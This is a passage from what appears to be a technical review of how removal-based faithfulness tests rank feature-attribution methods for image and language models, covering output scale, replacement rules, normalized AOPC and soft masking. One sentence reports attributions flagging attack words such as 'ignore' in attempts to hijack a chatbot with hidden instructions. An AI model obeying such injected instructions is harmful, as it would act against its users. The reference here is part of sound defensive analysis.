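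| | Deletion, log-odds | 2.268 | **2.772** | 2.462 | 2.681 | 0.373 |
| | Mask, probability | 0.312 | **0.405** | 0.341 | 0.391 | 0.086 |

With deletion, the four methods rank in the same order on both scales in three of the four settings. The exception is the multiple-choice triage question, where LIME leads by 0.011 when scored in probability and KernelSHAP run on probabilities leads by 0.057 when scored in log-odds. Of the 24 pairs of methods across the four settings, changing the scale reverses one and turns another into a tie. The margins in the reversed pair are so small that a different sample of inputs might well change the order.

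Switching from comprehensiveness to sufficiency changed the results much more than changing the output scale did. Delaunay also measured sufficiency in probability, and the method that scored best on it differs from the one that scored best on comprehensiveness in all four settings. On the multiple-choice e-SNLI question, leave-one-out is the worst of the four methods on comprehensiveness but the second best on sufficiency.

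The mask placeholder reversed the order of two of the 24 pairs, both LIME against KernelSHAP on the probability scale, and changed which method scored best in one setting. It lowered the comprehensiveness of every attribution method but raised that of the random control in all four settings. On the multiple-choice e-SNLI question, the gap between the best method and the random control shrank from 0.469 to 0.301. This fits Delaunay's explanation that the placeholder is unfamiliar to these models, so inserting it disrupts them whichever words it replaces. The methods also use the replacement rule in their coalitions, so the attributions probably changed along with the test.

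To compare results across models, Delaunay ran the same 24 inputs on each of the four smaller models. In a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, adjusted for 11 comparisons, the log-odds version of KernelSHAP beat the probability version on log-odds comprehensiveness (p = 0.004). There was no clear difference on probability comprehensiveness (p = 0.606). A more cautious reading of these results is that an attribution fitted in log-odds does better on a test in log-odds, although someone who saw only the first result could conclude that log-odds make KernelSHAP more faithful.

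When faithfulness was scored in probability, the KernelSHAP version fitted in probability was slightly ahead on three of the four models, by at most 0.013, but the log-odds version was ahead by 0.026 on Clef-Flash-9B. The p-value of 0.004 may also be too low, because results for the same input on four related models are not independent. Delaunay adds a test that counts each input only once for the comparison with leave-one-out, but reports no such test for the two versions of KernelSHAP.

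The Wilcoxon test itself depends on the scale, because it ranks the differences between two methods by size across inputs. In the two-input example, input 2 has the larger difference in probability, but input 1 has the larger difference in log-odds. A sign test would avoid this if the methods were compared at a single number of removed words, because it counts only how many inputs each method wins on.

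### The clipping constant

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, and software may round an extreme output to one of those values. Delaunay therefore raises every probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and lowers every probability above 0.9999 to 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to between −9.21 and 9.21. For one input and one removal, this clipping can turn a win into a tie but cannot reverse it.

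The constant affects how much extreme inputs count in an average. A removal that takes the model from near certainty to almost zero gives a drop of 13.8 with a constant of 0.001, 18.4 with 0.0001 and 23.0 with 0.00001. Delaunay tried all three constants and found that the feature rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.998 and the same top five features. That check supports the attributions but does not cover the average comprehensiveness scores, which could shift even if every attribution stayed the same.

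### Tests with a planted answer

When the correct answer is known, we can compare the two versions of KernelSHAP without choosing a scale for the test. Delaunay wrote 86 cases whose instructions contain a secret rule, such as classifying a note as "immediate" if it mentions the code word "velvet". The note is otherwise routine, and without the rule the probability of "immediate" is below 0.02. Some rules apply when the note contains any one of two or three code words (OR), and others apply when it contains two words together (AND). Delaunay scored attributions only where the model followed the rule. Tev1-0.8B followed it in 33.7 percent of evaluations, and the larger models followed it in 88.4 to 96.5 percent.

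The output scale made little difference to finding the code words. With OR rules, the probability and log-odds versions of KernelSHAP both ranked every code word at the top. With AND rules, the probability version found every code word and the log-odds version found 98 percent. Leave-one-out found only 71 percent with two-word OR rules and 64 percent with three-word OR rules, because deleting one code word leaves another that still triggers the rule.

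In the planted cases, a removal test can also disagree with the known answer. In one group, the note contains a decoy next to the real code word. LIME always ranked the code word first, while leave-one-out did so 95.8 percent of the time. LIME scores higher on comprehensiveness measured in probability, 0.743 to 0.741, but leave-one-out scores higher in log-odds, 6.356 to 6.340. The probability result matches the known answer here, but the margin is too small to recommend that scale in general.

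The scale mattered more when Delaunay asked whether an explanation could tell an OR rule from an AND rule. Individual Shapley values cannot, since both rules split the credit equally between two code words. Delaunay therefore measured interactions between pairs of words. For words i and j, the interaction is

v(both) − v(i alone) − v(j alone) + v(neither)

averaged over coalitions of the other words. A perfect OR rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in probability, and a perfect AND rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The table gives the share of cases in which the Shapley interaction index, a standard form of this average, identified the rule:

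| Planted rule | Interactions in probability | Interactions in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of two words | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any one of three words | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Two words together | 100% | 92.0% |

With 28 evaluations for each OR rule, the gains from log-odds are 5 and 9 cases. Delaunay attributes these gains to saturation, where one code word already brings the probability close to its maximum. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect two-word OR rule would still have a strong interaction of −1 in probability. The failures must also include cases where the model didn't follow the OR rule perfectly. Log-odds do worse for AND rules because they magnify small fluctuations near zero.

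So even when the answer is known, the better scale depends on how the words combine. Delaunay's results on attempts to hijack a chatbot with hidden instructions support this. For Clef-Flash-9B's multiple-choice question, where the probabilities are close to 1, 22.8 percent of the top words from log-odds KernelSHAP were typical attack words such as "ignore", compared with 8.7 percent for the probability version. Leave-one-out, measured in probability, reached 32.8 percent, higher than both.

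### Normalizing by what is attainable

Inputs also differ in how far any explanation could lower the output. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, study this with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It removes the features one at a time in ranked order and averages the drop over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the top i features) ]

Perfect explanations of two models can get different AOPC scores even when the models have the same output. Suppose two linear models each have four features and an output of 1.0. In the first, the features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing them in the correct order gives total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to an AOPC of 0.75. In the second, the features contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the AOPC is 0.90. The second model scores higher because it relies on fewer features. Interactions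 between features also affect the highest attainable AOPC. With two pairs of features worth 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.60 if either feature of a pair is enough and 0.925 if the model needs both.

The limits also vary in trained models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averages about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling the score for each input:

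normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest attainable) / (highest attainable − lowest attainable)

Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders of removal, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a beam search builds the orders step by step and keeps only the best few. Keeping five was enough on four of the five datasets, but the dataset of news articles required 1,000.

For one model and one input, normalization subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it cannot reorder methods. When scores are averaged over inputs, normalization gives more weight to inputs with a narrow attainable range, so it could reorder methods in the same way as a change of output scale. Edin and colleagues measured how often normalization reorders methods, using eight attribution methods and twelve language models. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the orders before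 and after normalization, which is the share of method pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Here, sufficiency means removing the least important features first.

| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
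| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization often reorders models. A correlation of 0.25 means that more than a third of model pairs switched order. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare models on AOPC without normalization, and these comparisons may not hold. Normalization rarely reorders methods on a single model. Edin and colleagues conclude that it is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and dataset, although they caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. The lowest correlation for methods, 0.81, means that about one pair in ten switched order, so two methods with similar scores could still switch.

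Normalized scores still depend on the output scale. In the two-input example, suppose that M leaves the lowest attainable output on input 1 and the highest on input 2, and N does the reverse. Each method then scores 1 on one input and 0 on the other, so they tie on every scale. A third method that leaves 0.97 on input 1, halfway between M and N in probability, scores 0.50 there in probability but 0.68 in log-odds, so its rank against other methods can change with the scale.

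## How the replacement rule changes rankings on image models

For the linear model f = 3a + 2b at a = 4, b = 5, the Shapley values rank a first with the reference (0, 0) and b first with the reference (3, 3). A removal test might seem able to settle which ranking is more faithful. The test removes the top feature of each ranking and checks which removal leaves the lower output, starting from 22:

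| Value the test fills in | Output without a | Output without b | Ranking that scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | a first (reference 0) |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | b first (reference 3) |

Each ranking beats the other when the test replaces features with that ranking's own reference value, so neither result is evidence that the ranking is more faithful. The same thing happens in every linear model. If the weights are w, replacing feature i with the value r(i) lowers the output by w(i) × (x(i) − r(i)), which is the feature's Shapley value with reference r. In nonlinear models the two quantities differ, but a method can still score higher because it shares the test's settings.

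### Two propositions about linear models

*Back to the Baseline* makes a similar argument about well-known attribution methods, which fall into two groups in a linear model. The first group contains gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and so gives feature i the score w(i)x(i), and methods that rank features in the same order. These are Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, leave-one-out with zeros as the filler, and the attribution method from *RISE*. The second group gives feature i the score w(i). It contains the plain gradient, which image researchers call saliency, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

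The first proposition concerns a deletion test that replaces features with zero. If u(j) is the feature removed at step j, it is still present for the first j − 1 steps, so the deletion score is

a constant + Σ (j − 1) × w(u(j)) x(u(j))

The sum is smallest when the largest products are removed first, because they then have the smallest multipliers. Gradient × input and its equivalents therefore get the best (lowest) score. The paper's proof lists the multipliers in reverse order, but its conclusion is correct.

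The second proposition has a sign error that does affect the conclusion. Here the test adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to each removed feature, and the paper concludes that saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal. But this noise has a mean of one half, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output. The feature at step j stays noisy for d − j + 1 of the d steps, so the expected score is

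d × f(x) + ½ Σ (d − j + 1) × w(u(j))

This is smallest when the lowest weights come first, which is the reverse of saliency's order. In the example, perturbing a first gives expected outputs of 23.5 and then 24.5, while perturbing b first gives 23 and then 24.5. Saliency puts a first, so it gets the worse score. The proposition becomes true if the test subtracts the noise instead of adding it. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score.

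The paper's broader claim still holds after the correction, since the best method depends on the replacement rule. However, the noise rule in its experiments fills the removed region with noise instead of adding noise to it. In a linear model, that rule lowers the expected output by w(i) × (x(i) − ½), which favours attributions with a reference of one half over both groups of methods.

With its sign corrected, a corollary extends the results to insertion by showing that the best order for deletion is also the best for insertion under the same rule. Linear models therefore give no reason to expect insertion rankings to be steadier than deletion rankings.

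### Rankings on trained classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested four attribution methods on a trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Gradient × input ranked first when the most relevant pixels were replaced with the dataset's mean colour. When they were replaced with random colours, a version of SHAP for neural networks ranked first.

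They also removed the least relevant pixels first. If the attribution is good, the output should then stay high. Both replacement rules gave the same ranking in this test, which was the reverse of the usual one. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, was among the best methods. One reason is that it assigns low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, and removing those has little effect on the classifier's output.

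Rankings also varied from image to image under a single replacement rule. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. They caution that because they tested only one model on one task, their results show only that such tests can be inconsistent.

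Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, give a clear example of the replacement rule changing rankings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The scores below are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

| Method | Pixels replaced with uniform noise | Pixels blurred |
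|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Blurring moves LRP from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of replacement rule, patch size and normalization for settings that would favour a chosen method. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. But a clear enough lead can survive a change of settings. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3 percent to less than 1 percent.

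*Back to the Baseline* compares more methods and rules. It applies over 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, and computes deletion scores on more than 2,000 images. The 11 replacement rules are:

- a single colour: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median, or the image's own mean
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the removed pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
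- the image with the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled

The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement rule that a researcher could choose a rule to favour a particular method. The ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer (ViT), which the paper tested with nine rules and 6,000 explanations. The paper's charts establish that deletion rankings are unstable, but it does not report how often a given pair of methods swaps places.

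Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50, across 11 rules and 14,000 explanations. On the transformer they were slightly unstable.

### Why a steady insertion ranking can mislead

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which is usually unlike anything in the training data. The paper measures how unusual an image is by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution by this measure. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

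The shapes of the curves help explain the difference. A deletion curve usually falls quickly, so most of its area comes from the first few steps, when the picture is almost whole. If an insertion curve reaches its ceiling once 10 percent of the pixels are back and then stays flat, about half of its area comes from images with more than 45 percent of their pixels missing. Comparisons between methods probably depend even more on images with many missing pixels, because two insertion curves differ mainly before both reach their ceiling.

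According to *Back to the Baseline*, insertion favours attributions that bring the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps. An attribution that restores a recognizable patch early would do well under many replacement rules, even if it ranked the remaining pixels badly. This is a plausible reason for the stable rankings, but the paper does not test it separately, for example by comparing rules that differ only in how far they push the image from the training data.

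### Removing information without breaking the image

The paper evaluates each replacement rule on how well it removes the information in a region and how close it keeps the image to the training data. It measures removal by how much the network's logits shrink as the rule replaces more of the image. None of the 11 rules did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information pushed images out of distribution faster.

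Some replacement rules also add information. An image made entirely of replacement pixels should leave the network undecided, but the ResNet50 confidently assigned some of these images to a class. The deletion curve may then fall partly because the filler is evidence for another class. If the filler is evidence for the class being explained, the output may hardly fall.

Generative models can fill a gap with realistic content, but this may put back what the test meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution highlights the snow, the test deletes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output for "husky" stays high, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. In another of the paper's examples, one attribution selects pixels at random and another selects them in a structured way. The generative model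 restores the same content in both cases, so the deletion scores are the same.

*Back to the Baseline* proposes using an optimizer to search, for each network, for a replacement image that brings all activations in the second-to-last layer to zero, so that only the last layer's constant terms contribute to the logits. To keep the image somewhat natural, the optimizer fixes the strengths of its spatial frequencies at the dataset average and adjusts only their phases. In the paper's measurements, this rule gave a better trade-off than the others, removing information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data.

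Part of that advantage follows from how the image is made. Its activations are close to zero, so its distance from the nearest training image is at most slightly more than the length of the shortest activation vector in the training set. Its logits are also small by design, unless the constant terms are large. Neither property is guaranteed for the mixed images in the middle of a test, which are half photograph and half filler.

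The optimizer may also fail to find the best image. The images for nine networks looked very different, so there is no common filler for comparing networks. The paper does not check the resulting rankings against cases with a known answer, so the better trade-off does not yet show that the rankings are more accurate.

### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to make the replacement rule matter less by changing the score. They compute the area under the output curve twice, once removing the most important regions first and once removing the least important first, and subtract:

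combined score = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

Removing the least important regions first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. The combined score is therefore the insertion score minus the deletion score, both computed with the same replacement rule.

Their example with three methods shows why one direction alone can mislead. "Training images" means the filler comes from random training photographs, and "diffusion" means a generative model fills the gaps.

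| Rank | Training images, most important first | Training images, least important first | Diffusion, most important first | Diffusion, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

They explain such changes by how much each test lets a method improve on a random control. Suppose that under a harsh rule, replacing regions in random order gives an average output of 0.1. An attribution can then beat the random order by at most 0.1 when the most important regions are replaced first, but by up to 0.9 when the least important are replaced first. Under a mild rule with a random average of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The two limits always sum to 1, so the combined score leaves the same room for improvement under every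 rule. In their experiments, the methods' scores did differ more under mild rules when the most important regions were replaced first, and under harsh rules when the least important were.

Blücher and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 setups. Removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23. Combining the two scores gave only 7, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The setups also varied the network (two were used) and the number of image regions (25 to 5,000), so the filler did not cause all of the variation. The number of regions predicted the rankings at least as well as the choice of filler did. A method may also really be more faithful on one network than on another.

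*Back to the Baseline* disputes the result. With 12 methods and 10 replacement rules on a ResNet50, it found the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion. It attributes the difference to the earlier study not using rules that remove a lot of information. That may be right, but a longer list of methods would probably look less stable anyway, because 12 methods form 66 pairs that could swap, while six form 15. Nobody has yet reported reversals counted the same way for both sets of rules.

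The linear example shows that combining the two directions cannot remove the advantage of shared settings. When the test fills in zeros, the output for the ranking with a first is 10 after its top feature is removed and 12 after its bottom feature is removed, a difference of 2. The difference for the ranking with b first is −2. When the test fills in threes, the differences are −1 and 1, so each ranking still scores higher under its own reference. The combined score corrects for differences in how much the output can change in each direction, but it still measures effects relative to the values the test fills in.

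Switching to the combined score can alone change which method ranks first. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for images and text, reports results for a ResNet50. Integrated Gradients had the largest average drop when the most relevant regions were removed first (0.709, against 0.701 for SmoothGrad and 0.628 for Grad-CAM). On the combined score, the area between the two curves, Grad-CAM ranked first with 0.424, followed by Integrated Gradients with 0.377 and SmoothGrad with 0.369.

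### How much shared settings are worth

Blücher and colleagues also directly measured the advantage of matching. They computed Shapley values for 25 regions per image with four fillers and tested each version with all four. The table shows how far each version fell behind the matched one, in thousandths of the combined score. "Image colour" is a single colour sampled from the picture, and "inpainting" is a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap.

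| Filler for the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training images | Test: image colour | Test: inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training images | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Image colour | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| Inpainting | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

The matched version does better in three of the four tests and slightly worse in the other. Its advantage ranges from almost nothing to about 0.07.

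In the inpainting test, matched Shapley values scored 0.47, and the worst mismatched version scored 0.40. LRP, the best of the other methods, scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked first even without matching. But matching raised the score by up to 0.07, more than the 0.05 gap between the worst mismatched version and LRP, so it could change which method ranks first when scores are closer.

*BEE* (2024) adapts its explanations to the test that will score them. It learns which types of reference usually score well on a particular test, draws eight references for each image, and keeps the explanation with the best score. Its references replace the network's internal activations or attention weights, so they do not simply copy the test's filler. The best type of reference still depended on the test. Uniform noise gave the best explanation for 51 percent of images under deletion, and normal noise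 for 41 percent under insertion.

On a ResNet101, a deeper relative of the ResNet50, *BEE* beat ten other methods on all eight tests. Its deletion score was 11.2, against 13.2 for the best competitor, and its insertion score was 51.2, against 48.1. The paper reports that the trends held when the tests used other masking values, so the wins do not depend on using black. But *BEE* keeps whichever of eight explanations scores best on the test, which gives it an advantage over methods that produce only one. A fairer comparison would let every method choose among eight references, or would score the chosen explanation on a test that was not used to choose it.

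## How the replacement rule changes rankings on language models

Unlike a test on images, a test on text can delete tokens and shorten the input. Shilpika and colleagues point out that many implementations instead replace the removed tokens with a fixed token to keep the length stable. The test included with *DMDIntel* (2026), an attribution method for language models, overwrites the top tokens with whitespace.

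### What it means to remove a word

Suppose a test removes "gorgeous" and "seductive" from the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". The model's input then depends on the rule (the filler words are invented):

| Rule | Input after removal | Length | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a witty movie | Shorter | Sometimes survives | Loses the two words |
| Mask token | a ▢ witty ▢ movie | Same | Has marked gaps | Depends on what training taught the model about masks |
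| Infill from other examples | a on witty season movie | Same | Broken | May gain stray evidence |
| Generated counterfactual | a clumsy witty tedious movie | About the same | Intact | Shifts towards another answer |
| Soft masking | Some embeddings randomly set to zero | Same | No longer a text | Partly erased |

Deletion can reverse a text's meaning, even though it seems the most neutral of these rules. Removing "not" from "not good", for example, leaves an ordinary word with the opposite meaning. Deletion also joins words that were not neighbours. It damages the text most when a test keeps only the top-ranked words, since keeping a fifth of a 500-word review leaves 100 words with hardly any complete sentences.

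Mask tokens suit models such as BERT, which learn by restoring hidden words, and masked diffusion models such as Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that Steerling-8B's training masks each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1. The model therefore trains on text ranging from intact to fully masked, and the mask comes to represent "no information at this position".

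Decoder-only models such as Llama and Qwen learn to predict each token from the real tokens before it. They don't learn in that training that a mask stands for a missing word, so they process it as an odd token in the sentence. This fits Delaunay's finding that a mask placeholder disrupted decision models whichever words it replaced.

### Fifty random controls

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infill on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were sentiment in short sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and in long film reviews (IMDB), e-SNLI, and the topic of news articles (AG News), with 500 examples each. The attributions came from gradients and from attention weights averaged over all layers and heads.

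The infill tokens came from other examples in the same dataset and were filtered to exclude words that reveal the label. The filter blocked 49 tokens on SST-2 but none on AG News, where it missed 18 topic words. In a check of 490 examples, 3.7 percent contained such leaks, and their win rates differed from the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

The test keeps the top 20 percent of tokens, r, and deletes or replaces everything else. It then computes

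retention(r) = [ s(r kept) − s(∅) ] / [ s(x) − s(∅) ]

where s is the prediction score, x is the full text and ∅ is the same prompt with an empty text. A retention of 1 means that the kept words preserve the whole prediction signal, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of those sets that the attribution's own words beat.

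In the paper's example, the film phrase scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The pair beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent. Infilling the other words instead of deleting them lowers the score to 0.61, the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent.

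The win rate also does not depend on the output scale, provided that the full text scores higher than the empty one. It counts only which set leaves the higher output on each input, so averaging over inputs does not make it depend on the scale. Apart from sampling noise, a difference between win rates under deletion and infill therefore comes from the replacement rule.

Without random controls, general damage to the input can look like faithfulness. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the written reasoning of larger models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.86. But the chosen steps scored higher than only 20 percent of random sets, so removing almost any steps would have given a high score.

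### A reversal on e-SNLI

These are the win rates for attention, in percent, with deletion before the arrow and infill after it:

| Model | SST-2 | e-SNLI | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 → 52.4 | 64.0 → 68.2 | 70.8 → 73.2 | 44.0 → 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 → 45.5 | 66.6 → 65.5 | 57.0 → 51.1 | 50.3 → 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 53.2 → 52.7 | 86.4 → 42.6 | 56.0 → 56.9 | 71.3 → 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.2 → 51.5 | 85.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 49.4 | 52.5 → 75.3 |
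| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 → 59.6 | 77.3 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 59.8 | 94.9 → 96.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 → 56.1 | 71.1 → 67.5 | 51.7 → 42.7 | 83.8 → 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 → 53.9 | 63.7 → 65.5 | 49.4 → 46.7 | 84.6 → 80.5 |

The largest change is for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate falls from the highest of the seven models under deletion to the lowest under infill. Gradient's win rate barely changes, from 83.7 percent under deletion to 83.4 percent under infill. (In the paper's text, gradient "rises" to 83.4 percent, but the reported deletion figure makes this a fall of 0.3 points.) Attention therefore leads gradient by 2.7 points under deletion but trails it by 40.8 points under infill.

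The evidence that gradient beats attention under infill is stronger than the evidence that attention beats gradient under deletion. Infill separates the two methods by a wide margin, while attention's 95 percent confidence interval under deletion runs from 82.1 to 90.7 percent, which includes gradient's 83.7 percent. A researcher who used only deletion could have called attention slightly better and missed that it does worse than random words under infill. The reversal does not extend to the larger Llama-3.1, where gradient leads under both rules, by 97.2 to 85.2 percent and by 90.1 to 74.0 percent.

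Mask tokens reversed another ranking. On 100 SST-2 sentences with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8 percent against random word sets under deletion, compared with 52.8 percent for gradient. When the unknown-word token replaced the removed words, gradient led by 22.0 to 12.9 percent, and padding tokens gave nearly the same result. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking produces degenerate outputs in such models and leave it out of their main tests. But the random sets are masked in the same way, so damage that affected all sets equally would leave the win rate near 50 percent. Either the words that attention picks do worse than random words when surrounded by masks, or many outputs are identical and produce ties, which do not count as wins.

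### The usual size of the effect

Most gaps between deletion and infill are far smaller than 44 points. Attention's win rate is higher under deletion than under infill in two-thirds of the 21 settings with short texts. The signed gaps, which partly cancel when they go in opposite directions, have a median of 1.7 points and a mean of 4.6. The absolute gaps in the table have a median of 2.4 points and a mean of 5.7. Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI strongly affects the means, and without it the signed mean drops to 2.7.

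On long reviews, infill gives a higher win rate than deletion for four of the seven models, by as much as 22.8 points for Llama-3.1. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, whereas infill keeps its natural length. That may be right for the two Llama models, but deletion gives the higher win rate for GPT-2, LFM2 and DeepSeek on the same reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty take a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence of faithfulness. Switching rules changes whether attention meets this criterion in 5 of the 28 English settings, or 18 percent. In their sentiment tests in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, it does so in 9 of the 39 comparisons with valid results under both rules, so the English figure is not unusual.

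These counts concern whether attention beats random words. The ranking of attention against gradient often changes less between the two rules. On SST-2, attention beats gradient under both rules, and on IMDB the two methods have similar win rates for the more capable models.

The wording of the prompt can also change which method ranks higher. With GPT-2 on SST-2, attention scores 72.7 percent and gradient 62.0 percent with a standard prompt, but attention falls behind, 43.4 to 55.2 percent, with a minimal one. Gradient scored higher in 3 of the 14 combinations of task and prompt, each on a different task. A paper that specifies its replacement rule but not its prompt therefore omits a setting that can determine the ranking.

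Agreement between deletion and infill is some evidence that an attribution is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty checked this on cases where they treat the attribution's faithfulness as known. In four short reviews, the gradient method ranked a function word such as "a" above the sentiment words, and its win rate was zero under both rules. For two settings they call genuinely faithful, both rules gave win rates above 77 percent. But their only evidence that those two settings are faithful is the high win rates, so that half of the check is circular.

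### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft masking so that a test would use the attribution scores themselves and not just a list of top words. The sufficiency test keeps each element of a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score and sets the other elements to zero. The comprehensiveness test uses 1 minus the score as the probability. A token with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70 percent of its embedding in the sufficiency test and about 30 percent in the comprehensiveness test.

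Zhao and Aletras compared the hard and soft scores by how often an attribution scored better than a random one. Under soft comprehensiveness, the method DeepLIFT scored better 56.1 percent of the time, the highest rate of five methods. Under hard comprehensiveness, its rate was 37.2 percent, the second lowest. The average over all methods was 52.9 percent with soft masking and 39.4 percent with hard masking, so real attributions beat random ones more often with soft masking, but only slightly more often than chance.

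Soft masking has a bias that Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, traced to the average attribution score. In the version they study, the test keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding. Soft sufficiency is

max(0, D(∅) − D(x′)) / D(∅)

where D measures how far the model's next-token distribution moves from the one for the full text, x′ is the partly masked text and ∅ is an input of zeros. If the attribution scores are s(1), …, s(m), the test keeps s(1) + … + s(m) tokens on average. A method with higher scores keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original even if the method has chosen the words badly.

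Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average keeping probability equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ s(i)^α = π

All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The table shows soft sufficiency on IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one token's representation at a time.

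| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random control | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

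The random control keeps 80 words and ranks second in the original test. After the correction, it comes last, while attention rises from seventh to first and Value Zeroing from last to second. The correction changes the order of 17 of the 28 pairs of methods. Some of these changes may come from averaging over 19 targets, but the random control's high original score is hard to explain except by the number of words it kept.

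Suppose method M scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and method N gives the squares of these scores, 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. Both rank the words identically, but M keeps 2 words on average and N keeps 1.12. Correcting both to a target of 0.28 sets α to 2 for M and 1 for N, so both methods end up with N's probabilities and get the same score.

After the correction, the units of the scores still affect the test. If a researcher halves M's scores to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the same target requires α of about 0.915, which gives keeping probabilities of 0.43 for the top word and 0.23 for the others. The attribution has changed only by a constant factor, but the top word's advantage over the others is much smaller. Gradients and many other attributions do not naturally lie between 0 and 1, so researchers must choose how to rescale them, and that choice can affect the ranking.

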